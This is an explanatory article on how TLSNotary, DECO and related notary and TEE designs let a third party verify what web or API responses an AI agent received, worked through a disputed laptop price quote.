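# Proving what content an AI agent received from websites and APIs

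## Why a saved web response proves nothing to anyone else

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step of a task and carries it out by calling websites and other online services. Its actions often depend on what those services send back, such as a price or an account balance. Proving what an agent received means convincing someone who did not see the exchange that a particular server sent a particular response. A saved copy of the response cannot prove this, because the operator, the person or company that runs the agent and controls its software and logs, could have written it. Researchers have built several kinds of systems that provide better evidence, and most of the underlying techniques are older than today's agents.

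Suppose a company's purchasing agent asks a supplier's API (the interface through which other programs request data) for the price of a laptop. The API returns 612 dollars, and the agent orders 40 laptops, expecting to pay 24,480 dollars. The supplier then invoices the company for 28,480 dollars and maintains that its API quoted 712 dollars per laptop. The buyer gives an arbitrator the agent's log, which shows 612, and the supplier provides a server log that shows 712. Each log comes from a party with 4,000 dollars at stake.

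The buyer's log is weak evidence even by the standards of company records. Monitoring platforms such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect traces from inside the agent's own process (*Notarized Agents*, 2026), so an operator with bad incentives can rewrite a trace before the agent's owner sees it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent's host as the main adversary, since the host can tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, and show only the results it likes. The paper cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise tokens or authorize salary payouts. The laptop buyer may have done none of this, but could have, so the log doesn't prove what the agent received.

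### How TLS authenticates a response

The quote reached the agent over TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, which encrypts and authenticates traffic between a client and a server. The client, here the agent's software, had excellent grounds for accepting that the quote came from the supplier. Those grounds do not transfer to the arbitrator, and the reason lies in how a session works. Rescorla, in *RFC 9846*, the current specification of TLS 1.3, sets out a session that runs roughly like this:

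1. **Key exchange.** Client and server each choose a random secret and send the other a public value computed from it. In the elliptic-curve version, a client with secret *c* sends *c·G* and a server with secret *s* sends *s·G*, where *G* is a fixed public point on the curve. Both can then compute the same shared secret, because *c·(s·G) = s·(c·G)*. An eavesdropper who sees only the two public values cannot feasibly compute it.
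2. **Certificate.** The server sends a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. The server then signs a hash of the handshake so far with the matching private key. The client checks the signature and knows that it has exchanged keys with the holder of that domain.
3. **Session keys.** From the shared secret and a hash of the handshake, both sides derive the same session keys, with a separate key for each direction of traffic.
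4. **Encrypted records.** The server cuts its response into records of at most 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one with the key for its direction. The encryption also yields an authentication tag, a short checksum that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. If anyone alters the record on the way, decryption fails and the client closes the connection.

The server sends the laptop's price in step 4 without signing it. The server's signature in step 2 covers only the handshake, which took place before the agent asked about laptops.

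A valid tag shows the client that the server produced the record, because only the two of them hold the key and the client knows it did not produce the record itself. An outsider who sees the same tag cannot rule out the client, so in the laptop dispute the tag does not show which of the two litigants produced the record.

### How the client can forge a transcript

Suppose the server quoted a price of 712. The operator has the session keys and the transcript, which is the full record of requests and responses in the session. Forging a better price takes no special skill and doesn't require breaking a cipher. The operator keeps the genuine handshake, changes 712 to 612 in the response, and encrypts the new text under the key for server-to-client traffic, using the original record's header and place in the sequence. The result has a valid tag and is the same record the server would have sent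 if it had quoted 612.

The operator can then give the arbitrator the certificate, handshake, keys and encrypted records. Every check succeeds, because the certificate leads back to a trusted authority, the signature matches the handshake, the keys follow from the shared secret and the tag fits the forged text. The arbitrator learns only that the supplier's server completed a handshake with somebody at some unspecified time. The client can forge "arbitrary TLS session data", according to *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019).

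The supplier cannot prove what it sent either, since its server holds the same keys and could produce an equally valid transcript with 712 in it. Guarnizo and Szalachowski (2018) explain in *PDFS* that this is because the protocol's designers wanted confidentiality, integrity and authentication between the two ends of a connection, not non-repudiation, the property that a sender cannot later deny sending a message.

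The obvious fix is for the server to sign what it sends. *TLS-N* (Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues, 2018) presents a TLS extension in which the server, on request, signs a running summary of the whole conversation. This works only with websites that install the extension, so for any other supplier the evidence has to come from something other than the server's signature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, sets such designs aside because of the burden of adoption.

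### Why the witness has to be there at the time

Proof of what a server sent has to come from a second party who takes part in the session while it runs. TLSNotary, an open-source project of a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation, builds proofs of this kind. Its post *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* argues that a TLS session someone ran alone is no better evidence than a screenshot, and that no later cryptography can improve it. Any proof computed after the session relies on bytes that the client supplied and could have made up.

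Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, do not solve this problem on their own. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an identity system for agents that includes a proof about each TLS session. The proof shows that the server's certificate is valid, that the session key follows from the handshake secret, that the response decrypts under that key with a correct tag, and that the decrypted text matches a published hash. It is meant to stop an attacker from feeding an agent fabricated API responses. But an operator who knows the session key can encrypt a fabricated response that passes all four checks and yields a valid proof, so something beyond these checks has to establish what the server actually sent.

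A witness can do that in two main ways. It can hold a share of the session keys, so that the client cannot compute a tag alone, or it can relay the encrypted traffic and keep a copy before the client can substitute anything. Either way, it must act before the client has both the complete keys and the freedom to alter the records.

The roles in such a session have standard names, though the literature uses them loosely. The prover, here the agent or its operator, wants to show what a server sent. The verifier takes part in the live session and checks it. Often the person who needs convincing cannot be online during the session. The laptop arbitrator, for example, does not hear of the case until weeks later. A notary then takes the verifier's place and signs a statement of what it witnessed, called an attestation. According to TLSNotary's *Introduction*, the attestation covers the server's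 identity and commitments to the data, which are values that fix the data without revealing it. Anyone who receives the attestation later can check the signature. TLSNotary calls this person an "attestation verifier", which is confusing because they check a document and took no part in the session.

The live verifier receives a designated-verifier proof, which convinces only the party that took part. If the prover and verifier each hold a share of the session keys, they can combine their shares to forge anything an ordinary client could forge alone. A verifier that knows it did not collude can rule this out, but nobody else can.

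Suppose the buyer's finance department distrusts the contractor who operates the purchasing agent. It can run the verifier itself. If the check succeeds, the department has strong grounds to believe that the supplier quoted 612, and it doesn't need to trust a third party. The supplier will dismiss this evidence, and the arbitrator should too, because the finance department belongs to the buyer. To persuade the arbitrator, the buyer needs a notary with no stake in the price, and the arbitrator must still trust that the notary did not conspire with the buyer. Requiring attestations from several independent notaries makes conspiracy harder but does not eliminate the need for trust.

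Anyone can check a notary's signature, and so can a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), but neither can check that the notary was honest. The phrase "publicly verifiable", which is common in the marketing of these systems, therefore applies only to the signature.

### What "the agent saw this" contains

A buyer who says that the agent saw a price of 612 dollars is making several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

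The server's identity is the easiest fact to establish. The certificate and the signed handshake tie the session to a domain name, so once a trustworthy witness has vouched for the session, an ordinary certificate check is enough to confirm that domain. Business records are needed to show whether the domain belongs to the company named in the purchase contract.

A response means little without its request, so a useful proof of what a server said has to bind the two together. Ritzdorf and colleagues distinguish proof that a message came from its sender, proof that the recipient got it, and proof of a whole conversation in order. In their example, a web service answers "$10" to a query for one company's share price. Proof of origin would establish only that the service had once answered "$10". Similarly, 612 dollars might be the supplier's price for a cheaper model or for an order of 500. Binding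 a response to its request is harder with HTTP/1.x, a widely used family of web protocol versions, because its responses contain no reference to the request they answer.

The time of the quote matters because prices change. If the API returned 612 in the morning and 712 at noon, both logs in the laptop dispute could be genuine. A notary can help establish the time because it was online during the session. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the time of the session among the few details available to its notary. But a proof about one session does not rule out others. The operator could have queried the API ten times and kept only the lowest quote, and Grigor and colleagues concede that authenticating individual outputs does not stop a host from suppressing the rest.

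Evidence about the TLS session doesn't show whether the response reached the model unchanged. The operator's software decrypts the response before passing text to the language model, and it can change 712 to 612 in between. The evidence also doesn't show whether 612 was the right price. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server, and a supplier with a bug in its pricing software would still send a genuine response.

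### The cryptographic and hardware tools

A commitment fixes a value now so that its owner can reveal it later but cannot change it. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which the owner publishes the value's SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint, and others recompute it when the value is revealed. A bare hash would hide a laptop price poorly, because anyone could hash every plausible price until one matched, so practical schemes mix in a secret random number. A prover that commits to a transcript piece by piece can reveal some pieces and keep others hidden, which is called selective disclosure.

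With a zero-knowledge proof, the buyer could show that the committed price was below 650 dollars without revealing the price itself. The proof guarantees that the statement is true of the committed data, but not that the data came from the supplier.

**Multi-party computation (MPC)** lets several parties, each with a secret input, jointly compute a result without learning anything about the others' inputs beyond what the result reveals. In MPC-TLS, the prover and verifier use this method to act together as a single TLS client, each holding only shares of the session keys. The server handles this as an ordinary connection.

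A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The processor can attest which program runs inside it. If that program makes the TLS connection itself, it can serve as the witness. Anyone relying on it then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the strength of the isolation, and Zhang and colleagues already cited attacks on such hardware in 2019.

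Systems that give third parties web data with proof of its origin are called oracles, a term from blockchains, where smart contracts have no other way to get a price. Those that work with unmodified TLS servers are commonly called zkTLS, and *πCreds* (2026) reports that several are in production. The name is unreliable, because companies also use it for TEE-based products that contain no zero-knowledge proof, a practice criticized in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

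## TLSNotary: a witness who shares the session keys

In MPC-TLS, TLSNotary's main protocol, the witness holds a share of the session keys. The idea came from people who wanted to buy bitcoin by bank transfer. According to TLSNotary's history of the project, Dan Smidt suggested on the Bitcoin Talk forum in April 2013 that a buyer could use the bank's encrypted web session to prove that a payment had gone out. As in the laptop dispute, one party says it paid, the other says nothing arrived, and an arbitrator has only their word. An alpha version followed in June 2014 and a white paper that September.

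The original design depended on how TLS 1.0 and 1.1 derived session keys from a value called the pre-master secret. They put one half of the secret through a function based on the hash MD5 and the other half through one based on SHA-1, then combined the two outputs. Gibson (2014) explained in *TLSNotary*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that the client and auditor (today's prover and verifier) each generated one half of the secret. Each could therefore process its own half and pass on only what the other needed. The client ended up with every session key except the one that authenticates the server's messages. It downloaded the encrypted page, sent the auditor a hash of it, and only then received the missing key, too late to change the page.

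TLS 1.2 replaced the two functions with a single one based on SHA-256, which needs the whole secret at once. As websites upgraded, the original method stopped working. The project's browser extension, PageSigner, used two stopgaps, which TLSNotary described on its old blog. In version 2, a locked-down server at Amazon generated all the session keys. Version 3, in 2021, divided the keys again, but it exchanged 50 to 100 MB of data and took 30 to 90 seconds, while the original had usually finished within ten. In July 2023 a flaw came to light that let a PageSigner user create arbitrary proofs, and TLSNotary warned that nobody should trust proofs made with it. By then the developers were rebuilding the protocol from scratch with a 2022 grant from the Ethereum Foundation's research lab.

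### Splitting the shared secret

In the rebuilt protocol the prover opens the connection and exchanges all messages with the server, while the verifier talks only to the prover. The two jointly perform the client's part of the key exchange. TLSNotary's *Key Exchange* sets out the steps, which extend the exchange of *c·G* and *s·G* described earlier:

1. The server sends its public value *S = s·G*. The prover forwards it to the verifier.
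2. The prover picks a random secret *p* and the verifier picks a random secret *v*. The verifier sends *v·G* to the prover.
3. The prover adds the two public values and sends the server *p·G + v·G*. To the server this looks like any client's public value, with *p + v* as the client's secret.
4. The prover computes the point *p·S* and the verifier computes *v·S*. The sum of these points is the point that the server computes on its side, and its x-coordinate is the pre-master secret.

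Neither party can show the other its point, because whoever had both could compute the secret. They have to add the points without revealing them. If the prover's point is *(x₁, y₁)* and the verifier's is *(x₂, y₂)*, the x-coordinate of the sum is

*x = ((y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁))² − x₁ − x₂*

This formula is difficult because it mixes two kinds of arithmetic. Two parties can each work on their own numbers to add and subtract hidden values if their numbers add up to those values, or to divide and square them if their numbers multiply to those values. The protocol therefore converts sums into products for the fraction and the square, then converts the result back into a sum for the final subtractions.

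The conversions use oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two values and a receiver takes one. The sender does not learn which value the receiver took, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Suppose the prover holds 5, the verifier holds 3, and they want two numbers that add up to their product. For the lowest bit of the verifier's number, the prover picks a random number, say 7, and offers 7 (for a 0) or 7 + 5 = 12 (for a 1). For the next bit, which counts double, it picks 4 and offers 4 or 4 + 10 = 14. Both bits of 3 are 1, so the verifier takes 12 and 14, which add up to 26. The prover keeps −11, the negative of the sum of its two random numbers, and 26 − 11 = 15. The real protocol uses numbers of about 256 bits that wrap around at a fixed limit, so the verifier learns nothing from its total.

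At the end each party has a random-looking number, and the two numbers add up to the pre-master secret.

### Deriving the keys inside a garbled circuit

TLS turns the pre-master secret into session keys by hashing it repeatedly. A hash function has no convenient formula like the one for adding points, so the parties need a method that works for any computation. They use garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a circuit of logic gates and the other evaluates it without seeing the values that pass through it.

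A single AND gate is enough to show the method. The prover and the verifier each have a secret bit, and the gate outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. The prover invents two random strings, or labels, for each of the gate's three wires, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts the correct output label under each possible pair of input labels:

| Prover's bit | Verifier's bit | Labels that open the entry | Content of the entry |
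|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | P0 and V0 | Output label for 0 |
| 0 | 1 | P0 and V1 | Output label for 0 |
| 1 | 0 | P1 and V0 | Output label for 0 |
| 1 | 1 | P1 and V1 | Output label for 1 |

The prover shuffles the four entries and sends them to the verifier with the label for the prover's own bit. The verifier cannot tell whether that label stands for 0 or 1. It gets the label for its own bit by oblivious transfer, so the prover doesn't learn that bit. With one label for each input, the verifier can decrypt exactly one entry, which contains an output label. In a larger circuit, this label is an input to the next gate, and the prover reveals what the labels mean only for the final outputs.

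If a circuit is a single AND gate, a verifier whose input bit is 1 can learn the prover's bit from the output. TLSNotary's circuit for the session keys avoids this by giving each party only a share of the result, and each share looks random on its own. Computing a hash or an encryption takes many thousands of gates, and the prover has to send the verifier data for them.

To keep the circuits small, the parties do some of the hashing outside them. TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase* describes a version in which a circuit gives each party a different intermediate hash value, and the two then pass results back and forth. Both learn the last 16 bytes of the 48-byte master secret, which is derived from the pre-master secret and used to derive the session keys, but the other 32 bytes stay hidden. A last circuit gives each party its shares of the session keys.

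The prover builds the circuits, so a dishonest prover might build a faulty one that leaks part of the verifier's key share. TLSNotary checks for this after the connection closes, when the verifier's share no longer has to stay secret. The prover can then learn the share and must prove that the computation was correct. A prover could still steal a few bits without detection, but three stolen bits help no more than a guess with a one in eight chance of success, and the chance of escaping detection shrinks with every further bit. TLSNotary now uses QuickSilver, an interactive zero-knowledge protocol, for its proofs, having adopted it to reduce bandwidth and sensitivity to network delay.

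### Sending the request

Most TLS 1.2 connections of this kind encrypt with AES-GCM. The AES cipher turns the key and a counter into a stream of random-looking blocks, and the client combines these with its message bit by bit using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ. In TLSNotary, the prover and verifier feed their key shares into a garbled circuit, the prover adds the text of the request, and the circuit outputs the encrypted request. The verifier sees the encrypted request but not the API key in it.

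The request also needs an authentication tag, or the server will reject it. TLSNotary's *Computing MAC in 2PC* explains how the parties compute one together. The tag depends on a secret number *H*, which comes from the session key. For a message of a single 16-byte block *X*, the tag is *X·H* combined by XOR with a secret mask. The prover holds a share *H₁* and the verifier a share *H₂*, with *H = H₁ ⊕ H₂*, where ⊕ stands for XOR. Multiplication distributes over XOR in the arithmetic that AES-GCM uses, so

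*X·H = X·H₁ ⊕ X·H₂*

Each party computes its own term and adds its share of the mask. The verifier sends its result to the prover, who combines the two into a complete tag.

Each additional block in a message needs a higher power of *H*, up to *H*¹⁰²⁴ for a record of the maximum size. The parties cannot compute these powers directly from their shares, because expanding a power such as *(H₁ ⊕ H₂)³* leaves terms that contain both shares. So they again convert their shares into factors, separately raise the factors to the needed powers, and convert back. They need to do this only for the odd powers, which halves the work, because in this arithmetic the square of a sum equals the sum of the squares.

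The tag also created a security flaw in an earlier version, where the prover revealed its share of *H* after the connection closed so that the verifier could check for cheating. A verifier who controlled the network could make the prover believe that the connection had closed while it was still open. With the complete *H*, the verifier could then alter an encrypted request, give it a valid tag and send it to the server, for example changing the buyer's order from 40 laptops to 90. TLSNotary's *v0.1.0 alpha.6* removed the step in which the prover revealed its share.

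### Fixing the response before anyone can change it

The supplier's server answers with encrypted records, each with its tag. The verifier obtains a copy of the ciphertext before it releases its half of the key to the prover, who then decrypts the response and reads the price.

This order of events blocks the forgery described earlier. Suppose the server quoted 712 dollars and the operator wants the record to show 612. By the time the operator has the complete key and could compute a tag for 612, the verifier already holds the record in which the server encrypted 712. The operator can't compute that tag sooner because the key depends on the verifier's secret *v*. It also can't impersonate the supplier's server, because the handshake has to carry a signature that matches the supplier's certificate.

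Waiting to decrypt until the transcript is complete also saves joint computation, and TLSNotary's benchmarks rely on this. But an agent that must read one response before writing its next request has to either decrypt during the session, which takes more joint computation, or open a new session for each request.

The ciphertext commits the prover to the response, because only one text decrypts from it under the session key. But revealing the key to show the price would also reveal everything else, so the prover makes separate commitments to pieces of the text and proves in zero knowledge that they match the ciphertext. If the verifier is a notary, it then signs the attestation. According to TLSNotary's *Notarization*, the notary doesn't learn the text or which server sent it.

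During the handshake, the verifier receives a hash of all handshake messages, including the server's certificate. Because certificates are public, the verifier could try to identify the server by collecting them all and testing which one fits the hash. TLSNotary's *Server identity privacy* describes how random values in the handshake that the verifier doesn't know can defeat this attack. The notary still sees the time of the session, the number of round trips, the cipher in use and the lengths of requests and responses. An unusual pattern of lengths could hint at which service an agent was calling. TLSNotary also acknowledges that the server could detect the method through statistical analysis of the timing.

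### Showing the price and hiding the API key

The buyer's request for a quote contains an API key. Anyone who learned the key could place orders in the buyer's name, so the buyer cannot safely give the arbitrator the full transcript. The response may also include an account number or discounts that the buyer would rather keep private.

By default, the software commits separately to each part of the request and response, such as every header's name and value and every field in JSON, the data format most APIs use. TLSNotary's *Commit Strategy* explains that the commitments form the leaves of a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing values in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, called the root, remains. The notary signs only the root, so its attestation stays the same size however many pieces there are. The prover keeps the data needed to open each commitment in a private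 file, which grows by about 250 bytes per piece, or roughly 25 KB for a quote with 100 pieces.

Weeks later, the buyer can give the arbitrator the attestation along with a "presentation", TLSNotary's term for the parts of the transcript that the prover chooses to reveal. For the laptop quote these would be:

- the supplier's domain name and the handshake data that tie the session to its certificate
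- the part of the request that names the laptop model and the quantity of 40
- the response fields for the model, the currency and the unit price of 612 dollars

The header with the API key stays hidden. The arbitrator checks the notary's signature and the certificate, then recomputes the hashes from the revealed pieces up to the signed root. If the buyer had changed 612 to any other number, the result would not match the signed root.

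The buyer can still mislead the arbitrator by leaving things out, though. The response might list a unit price of 712 dollars and, in another field, a price of 612 dollars for orders of 500 or more. A buyer who revealed the number 612 without its field name would give a false impression using genuine data. The arbitrator should therefore ask to see the field names and everything near the price that could change its meaning.

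The buyer also has to choose in advance which parts of the session the software commits to. Committing to only a few ranges makes the file smaller, but the buyer can never reveal anything outside them. When nobody knows yet what a dispute will be about, committing to every field is worth the extra kilobytes.

### Where the time goes

Most of the overhead comes before the agent contacts the supplier. The prover uploads about 30 MB of garbled-circuit material to the verifier in advance, because servers close connections that take too long. On a cable connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, this takes at least 12 seconds.

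TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) gives run times for a request of 1 KB and a response of 2 KB, about the size of a price quote:

| Connection | Bandwidth and delay | Native program | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 20 Mbps, 20 ms | 14.9 s | 17.0 s |
| Mobile 5G | 30 Mbps, 30 ms | 10.8 s | 12.9 s |
| Fiber | 100 Mbps, 15 ms | 4.0 s | 6.2 s |

Browsers are slower because code running in them cannot use the processor's built-in instructions for AES. Agents that run as ordinary programs on a server don't have this limitation, and they usually have fast connections.

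Above about 100 megabits per second, bandwidth no longer limits the speed, and delay matters more. The prover and verifier exchange messages in about 40 rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before it, so every additional 100 milliseconds of delay per round adds about four seconds. An operator can reduce this delay by choosing a verifier close to the agent. The distance to the supplier's server matters much less.

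Sending data requires far more upload than receiving it. TLSNotary estimated in its FAQ that each session would need a fixed 25 MB of upload, plus about 10 MB for every kilobyte the client sends and 40 KB for every kilobyte it receives. This is because the parties have to encrypt the request together in garbled circuits while the connection is open, whereas the prover can process the response after it has the full key. By this estimate, a 1 KB request with a 100 KB response requires about 39 MB of upload. An agent that sent a 50 KB document to an API would upload more than 500 MB, so the method suits short queries much better than long ones.

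Later measurements in TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path*, from May 2026, show that preparation takes about 13 of the roughly 14.5 seconds a session lasts on a cable connection. An agent that expects to need a price quote could prepare while idle, provided a verifier is available, and would then wait only a second or two for the price. Preparing early doesn't change the amount of data.

The fast path in the title applies when the prover is willing to show the verifier all the data sent in one direction, such as the whole response. Normally the prover keeps the session key and proves in zero knowledge that the revealed text matches the ciphertext. Here it gives the verifier the key for that direction, and the verifier decrypts the records itself. The prover can't substitute a different key, because it still has to prove that the key was derived from the handshake.

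With the fast path, the run time stays at about 14.5 seconds for responses from 1 KB to 51 KB. If the prover hides even one byte of the response, the time at 51 KB rises to 17.4 seconds. The difference is negligible for a 2 KB price quote, but an agent that reads web pages would notice it. If the growth continued at the same rate, a 1 MB page would take about a minute longer with one byte hidden. The request can stay on the normal path, so the API key remains secret.

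On the fast path, the verifier reads the whole response. That suits a finance department checking its own purchasing agent. A buyer who uses an outside notary and doesn't want it to see the supplier's prices needs the slower zero-knowledge proof.

### Versions, readiness and who runs the notaries

In June 2026, the project's documentation listed support for TLS 1.2 only. Privacy Stewards of Ethereum (PSE), the lab that develops the software, had paused its work on TLS 1.3 by May, according to the roadmap in PSE's *TLSNotary*. Most servers still accept TLS 1.2, so the limitation rules out few suppliers today, but an agent can't use the protocol with a server that requires TLS 1.3. Other researchers have designed protocols for TLS 1.3, including DECO.

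In November 2025, TLSNotary's code repository still warned against using the software in production. The project released Beta 1 on 14 November 2026, describing the software as "used across real-world deployments" and general availability as still to come. The roadmap also mentions an internal security review with AI tools. Given the PageSigner flaw and the mistake in the tag computation, a company with large sums at stake would be wise to wait for an outside review too.

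Quantum computers pose a longer-term problem, because a large enough one could break both the handshake and the joint computation. IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation group that works on privacy for institutions, rates this risk as high and recommends notarizing long-lived data again once safer methods exist. The risk is a minor concern for a laptop quote that matters for a few months.

Anyone can run a notary, since the software is open source. Existing services come mostly from blockchain companies. Kynesys Labs' *TLSNotary SDK Module* documents one on the Demos network, where a customer pays one token for an attestation and more to store the proof on the blockchain. Tangle's *TLS Notary* describes notary servers that run on another decentralized network. Neither resembles an institution that a commercial arbitrator would recognize, such as an audit firm or a certification authority. The parties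 to a purchase contract would probably have to agree on a notary in advance.

### Trusting a notary less

The project's FAQ states that the protocol "does not have trust assumptions". This is true only for a verifier who takes part in the session. A dishonest notary could give the prover its key share early, let the prover rewrite the response, and sign the result.

The surest remedy is for the person who needs convincing to run the verifier, as the finance department can. This could also work between companies if the supplier ran a verifier for its customers, but a supplier willing to do that could more easily sign its quotes.

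A second option is to require attestations from several independent notaries. If the arbitrator requires three out of three, one honest notary can stop a fraud, but one offline notary can block an honest buyer. Accepting two out of three avoids that blockage but lets two corrupt notaries deceive the arbitrator. The protocol divides the keys between one prover and one verifier, so each notary needs its own session. Three notaries therefore require three requests to the supplier and about 90 MB of upload. This is tolerable for a price quote, which the agent can request again, but it fails for responses that occur only once, such as a payment confirmation. Splitting one notary's role among several machines would solve the problem, but according to TLSNotary this is not yet practical.

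Notaries can also put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Opacity Labs adds this to TLSNotary through restaking, where the same deposit backs several services at once. The deposit has to exceed what a notary could earn from fraud, which is easy for a dispute over 4,000 dollars and harder when one notary serves thousands of agents. The greater weakness is that a fraudulent attestation looks exactly like an honest one, so somebody has to find other evidence, such as a conflicting attestation from another notary, before the notary can lose the deposit.

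Finally, the notary's program can run in a TEE, so that the notary's owner cannot interfere with it. The Amazon server behind PageSigner's second version was an early step towards this, since even the developers could not log in to it. *Notary authorities à la certificate authorities*, an online proposal, goes further and proposes professional notary firms that would work only inside TEEs and pay heavy penalties for fraud. A TEE combined with MPC-TLS has less to protect than one that handles the connection alone, because it holds only one share of the session keys. An attacker who broke into it could help a prover forge quotes, but could not read the buyer's API key with that share alone.

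## DECO: proving statements about a response without showing it

With TLSNotary, the laptop buyer can show the arbitrator a price while hiding the API key. But the buyer might also have to prove to its bank that each laptop cost less than 650 dollars, the limit in a loan agreement, without revealing the price, because that would expose its discount. DECO, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2019, lets a prover show that such a statement about a server's response is true without revealing the response. *πCreds* traces the cryptographic systems now known as zkTLS back to DECO. DECO worked with TLS 1.2, which TLSNotary did not support at the time, and it needed no special hardware or changes to the server.

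The verifier begins a session by proposing a request template and a statement to test on the response. The template has gaps for the prover's secrets, such as "price of 40 laptops, model L14, with API key ___". The statement could be "the quoted price is below 650". If the prover agrees, the two run the session together. At the end the verifier knows the template, the message lengths, which server answered and whether the statement is true.

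### How a session runs

During the handshake, the prover and verifier split the session secret using the same elliptic-curve steps as TLSNotary's current protocol. The verifier also checks the server's certificate and signature, so unlike TLSNotary's notary, it always learns which server the agent called. The prover and verifier then derive the session keys in a joint computation with 779,213 AND gates, a number that later researchers worked to reduce.

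The next phase is the request. Zhang and colleagues explain it mainly for CBC-HMAC, a family of TLS 1.2 ciphers with one key for encryption and another for authentication tags. The prover receives the whole encryption key, and the parties share only the tag key. The tag of a request *m* is a hash of a hash,

*H(k₂ ‖ H(k₁ ‖ m))*

where *H* is SHA-256, ‖ joins two strings, and *k₁* and *k₂* both come from the tag key. SHA-256 works through its input block by block and carries an intermediate result from each block to the next. Since *k₁* fills the first block exactly, the parties process that block jointly and give the intermediate result to the prover, who cannot work back from it to the key. The prover then hashes the request alone, and the parties compute the short outer hash together. The joint work is therefore the same for a request of any length.

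The server's response leads to the commitment, where the order of events matters:

1. The prover receives the encrypted response. It has the encryption key, so it can already read the price, say 712 dollars.
2. The prover sends the verifier the encrypted records and its own share of the tag key.
3. The verifier sends back its share.
4. The prover puts the tag key together and checks that the response is authentic.

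As in TLSNotary, the buyer can't compute a tag for a false price until the verifier holds the record containing 712. Reading the response early doesn't help, because a buyer who encrypted "612" before step 2 would have to guess the tag.

AES-GCM, the more common cipher today, uses a single key for encryption and tags, so someone who knows the key can also cheat by finding a second key under which the same ciphertext decrypts to different text and still passes the tag check. DECO therefore makes the prover commit to its key share before it sees the verifier's share. The prover must later show that it decrypted the response with the committed key.

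### Opening part of a response

In the last phase, the prover generates its proof. Handing over the encryption key would expose the whole session. Proving in zero knowledge that it decrypted every block correctly takes a lot of computation, because a full record under CBC-HMAC has 1,027 AES blocks and each one adds an AES computation to the proof. Zhang and colleagues developed methods called selective opening that meet the most common needs with less computation.

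To reveal a full CBC-HMAC record, the prover sends the text unencrypted and proves only that the last three blocks are the encryption of its tag. The verifier now has the tag key and can recompute the tag from the text, so the proof needs three AES computations instead of 1,027. With AES-GCM, the prover can reveal a single 16-byte block, which takes three AES computations and one hash.

The prover can also reveal everything except a hidden part. Under CBC-HMAC, the work of proving this depends on how easily someone could guess what is hidden. If the hidden block contains a random API key, the prover reveals SHA-256's intermediate results before and after the block and proves that one hashing step connects them. If the block contains a laptop price, the verifier could use those results to test every plausible price until one fitted. The prover therefore has to keep the results secret and hide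 everything from the block to one end of the record, which adds many more hashing steps to the proof.

Either method can be the first step in proving a statement about hidden data. The buyer isolates the few bytes that contain the price, then proves in zero knowledge that the number in them is below 650.

### A genuine price from the wrong field

Selective opening alone would leave the buyer free to show a genuine number out of context, as with TLSNotary. Suppose the supplier's list price for the basic laptop is 612 dollars, and its quote for the version with more memory, which the agent asked for, is 712. The API replies in JSON:

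```
{
  "model": "L14",
  "quantity": 40,
  "list":  {"price": 612.00, "currency": "USD"},
  "quote": {"price": 712.00, "currency": "USD"},
  "reference": "PO-2231"
}
```

If the buyer reveals only `"price": 612.00`, the statement "the response contains a price below 650" is true, even though the supplier quoted 712. Zhang and colleagues call this a context-integrity attack and consider it a danger for every such system that lets users hide part of a response.

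A cheater can also plant the text before revealing it. In the DECO paper's example, a bank customer with a small balance sends customer service a message containing `"balance": $5000`, opens the page of pending messages in the same session, and reveals that string as if it were the account balance. The laptop buyer could try the same with the "reference" field if the API repeats whatever reference the buyer sends.

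The verifier can prevent this by specifying where in the response the revealed text must appear. For the laptop, it must appear in the "price" field inside the "quote" object. The direct way to prove the position is to parse the whole response inside the zero-knowledge proof, which is slow. DECO's two-stage parsing moves most of this work out of the proof.

In the first stage the prover parses the reply on its own computer, with no proof, and cuts out a short piece:

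```
"quote": {"price": 712.00, "currency": "USD"}
```

In the second stage it proves, without revealing the piece, that the piece occurs in the committed reply and parses as a complete field named "quote" whose price satisfies the statement. If the reply has only one field called "quote", the piece can only have come from that field. The buyer can't produce such a piece containing 612, so the proof fails.

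Planting the text in the reference doesn't help either. JSON puts a backslash before every quotation mark inside a text value, so a planted `"quote"` comes back as `\"quote\"`, which doesn't parse as a field name.

The shortcut would fail with "price" as the field name, because "price" occurs twice. JSON names are normally unique only within one object. In such cases the prover keeps everything from the start of the reply to the end of the relevant field, and the proof parses that longer piece to show which object the price belongs to. The verifier must know the API's format well enough to choose the right method. If the supplier later added a list of earlier quotes, each in its own "quote" field, a proof designed for the old format would no longer be safe.

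Hidden text can also change the meaning of a request. A buyer might reveal a web address up to `qty=40&key=` and hide the API key that follows. If the hidden text is `K7f2&qty=500` instead of just `K7f2`, some servers would treat the request as an order for 500. DECO's proof for requests therefore shows that the hidden text contains neither "&" nor "=", the characters used to add another parameter.

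### Three applications, tested in 2019

Zhang and colleagues built three applications. In the first, two people bet on whether a share price will reach a certain level, and the winner proves the outcome to an oracle without revealing the share or the level. In the second, a student proves from a university web page that she is over 18 without showing her date of birth. The third lets a shopper report a price that may be discriminatory. Generating and checking the proofs took:

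| Application | Time to prove | Time to check | Memory for proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a share price | 13.0 s | 0.01 s | 1.78 GB |
| Proof of age | 3.7 s | 0.01 s | 0.69 GB |
| Price discrimination | 12.7 s | 0.05 s | 0.92 GB |

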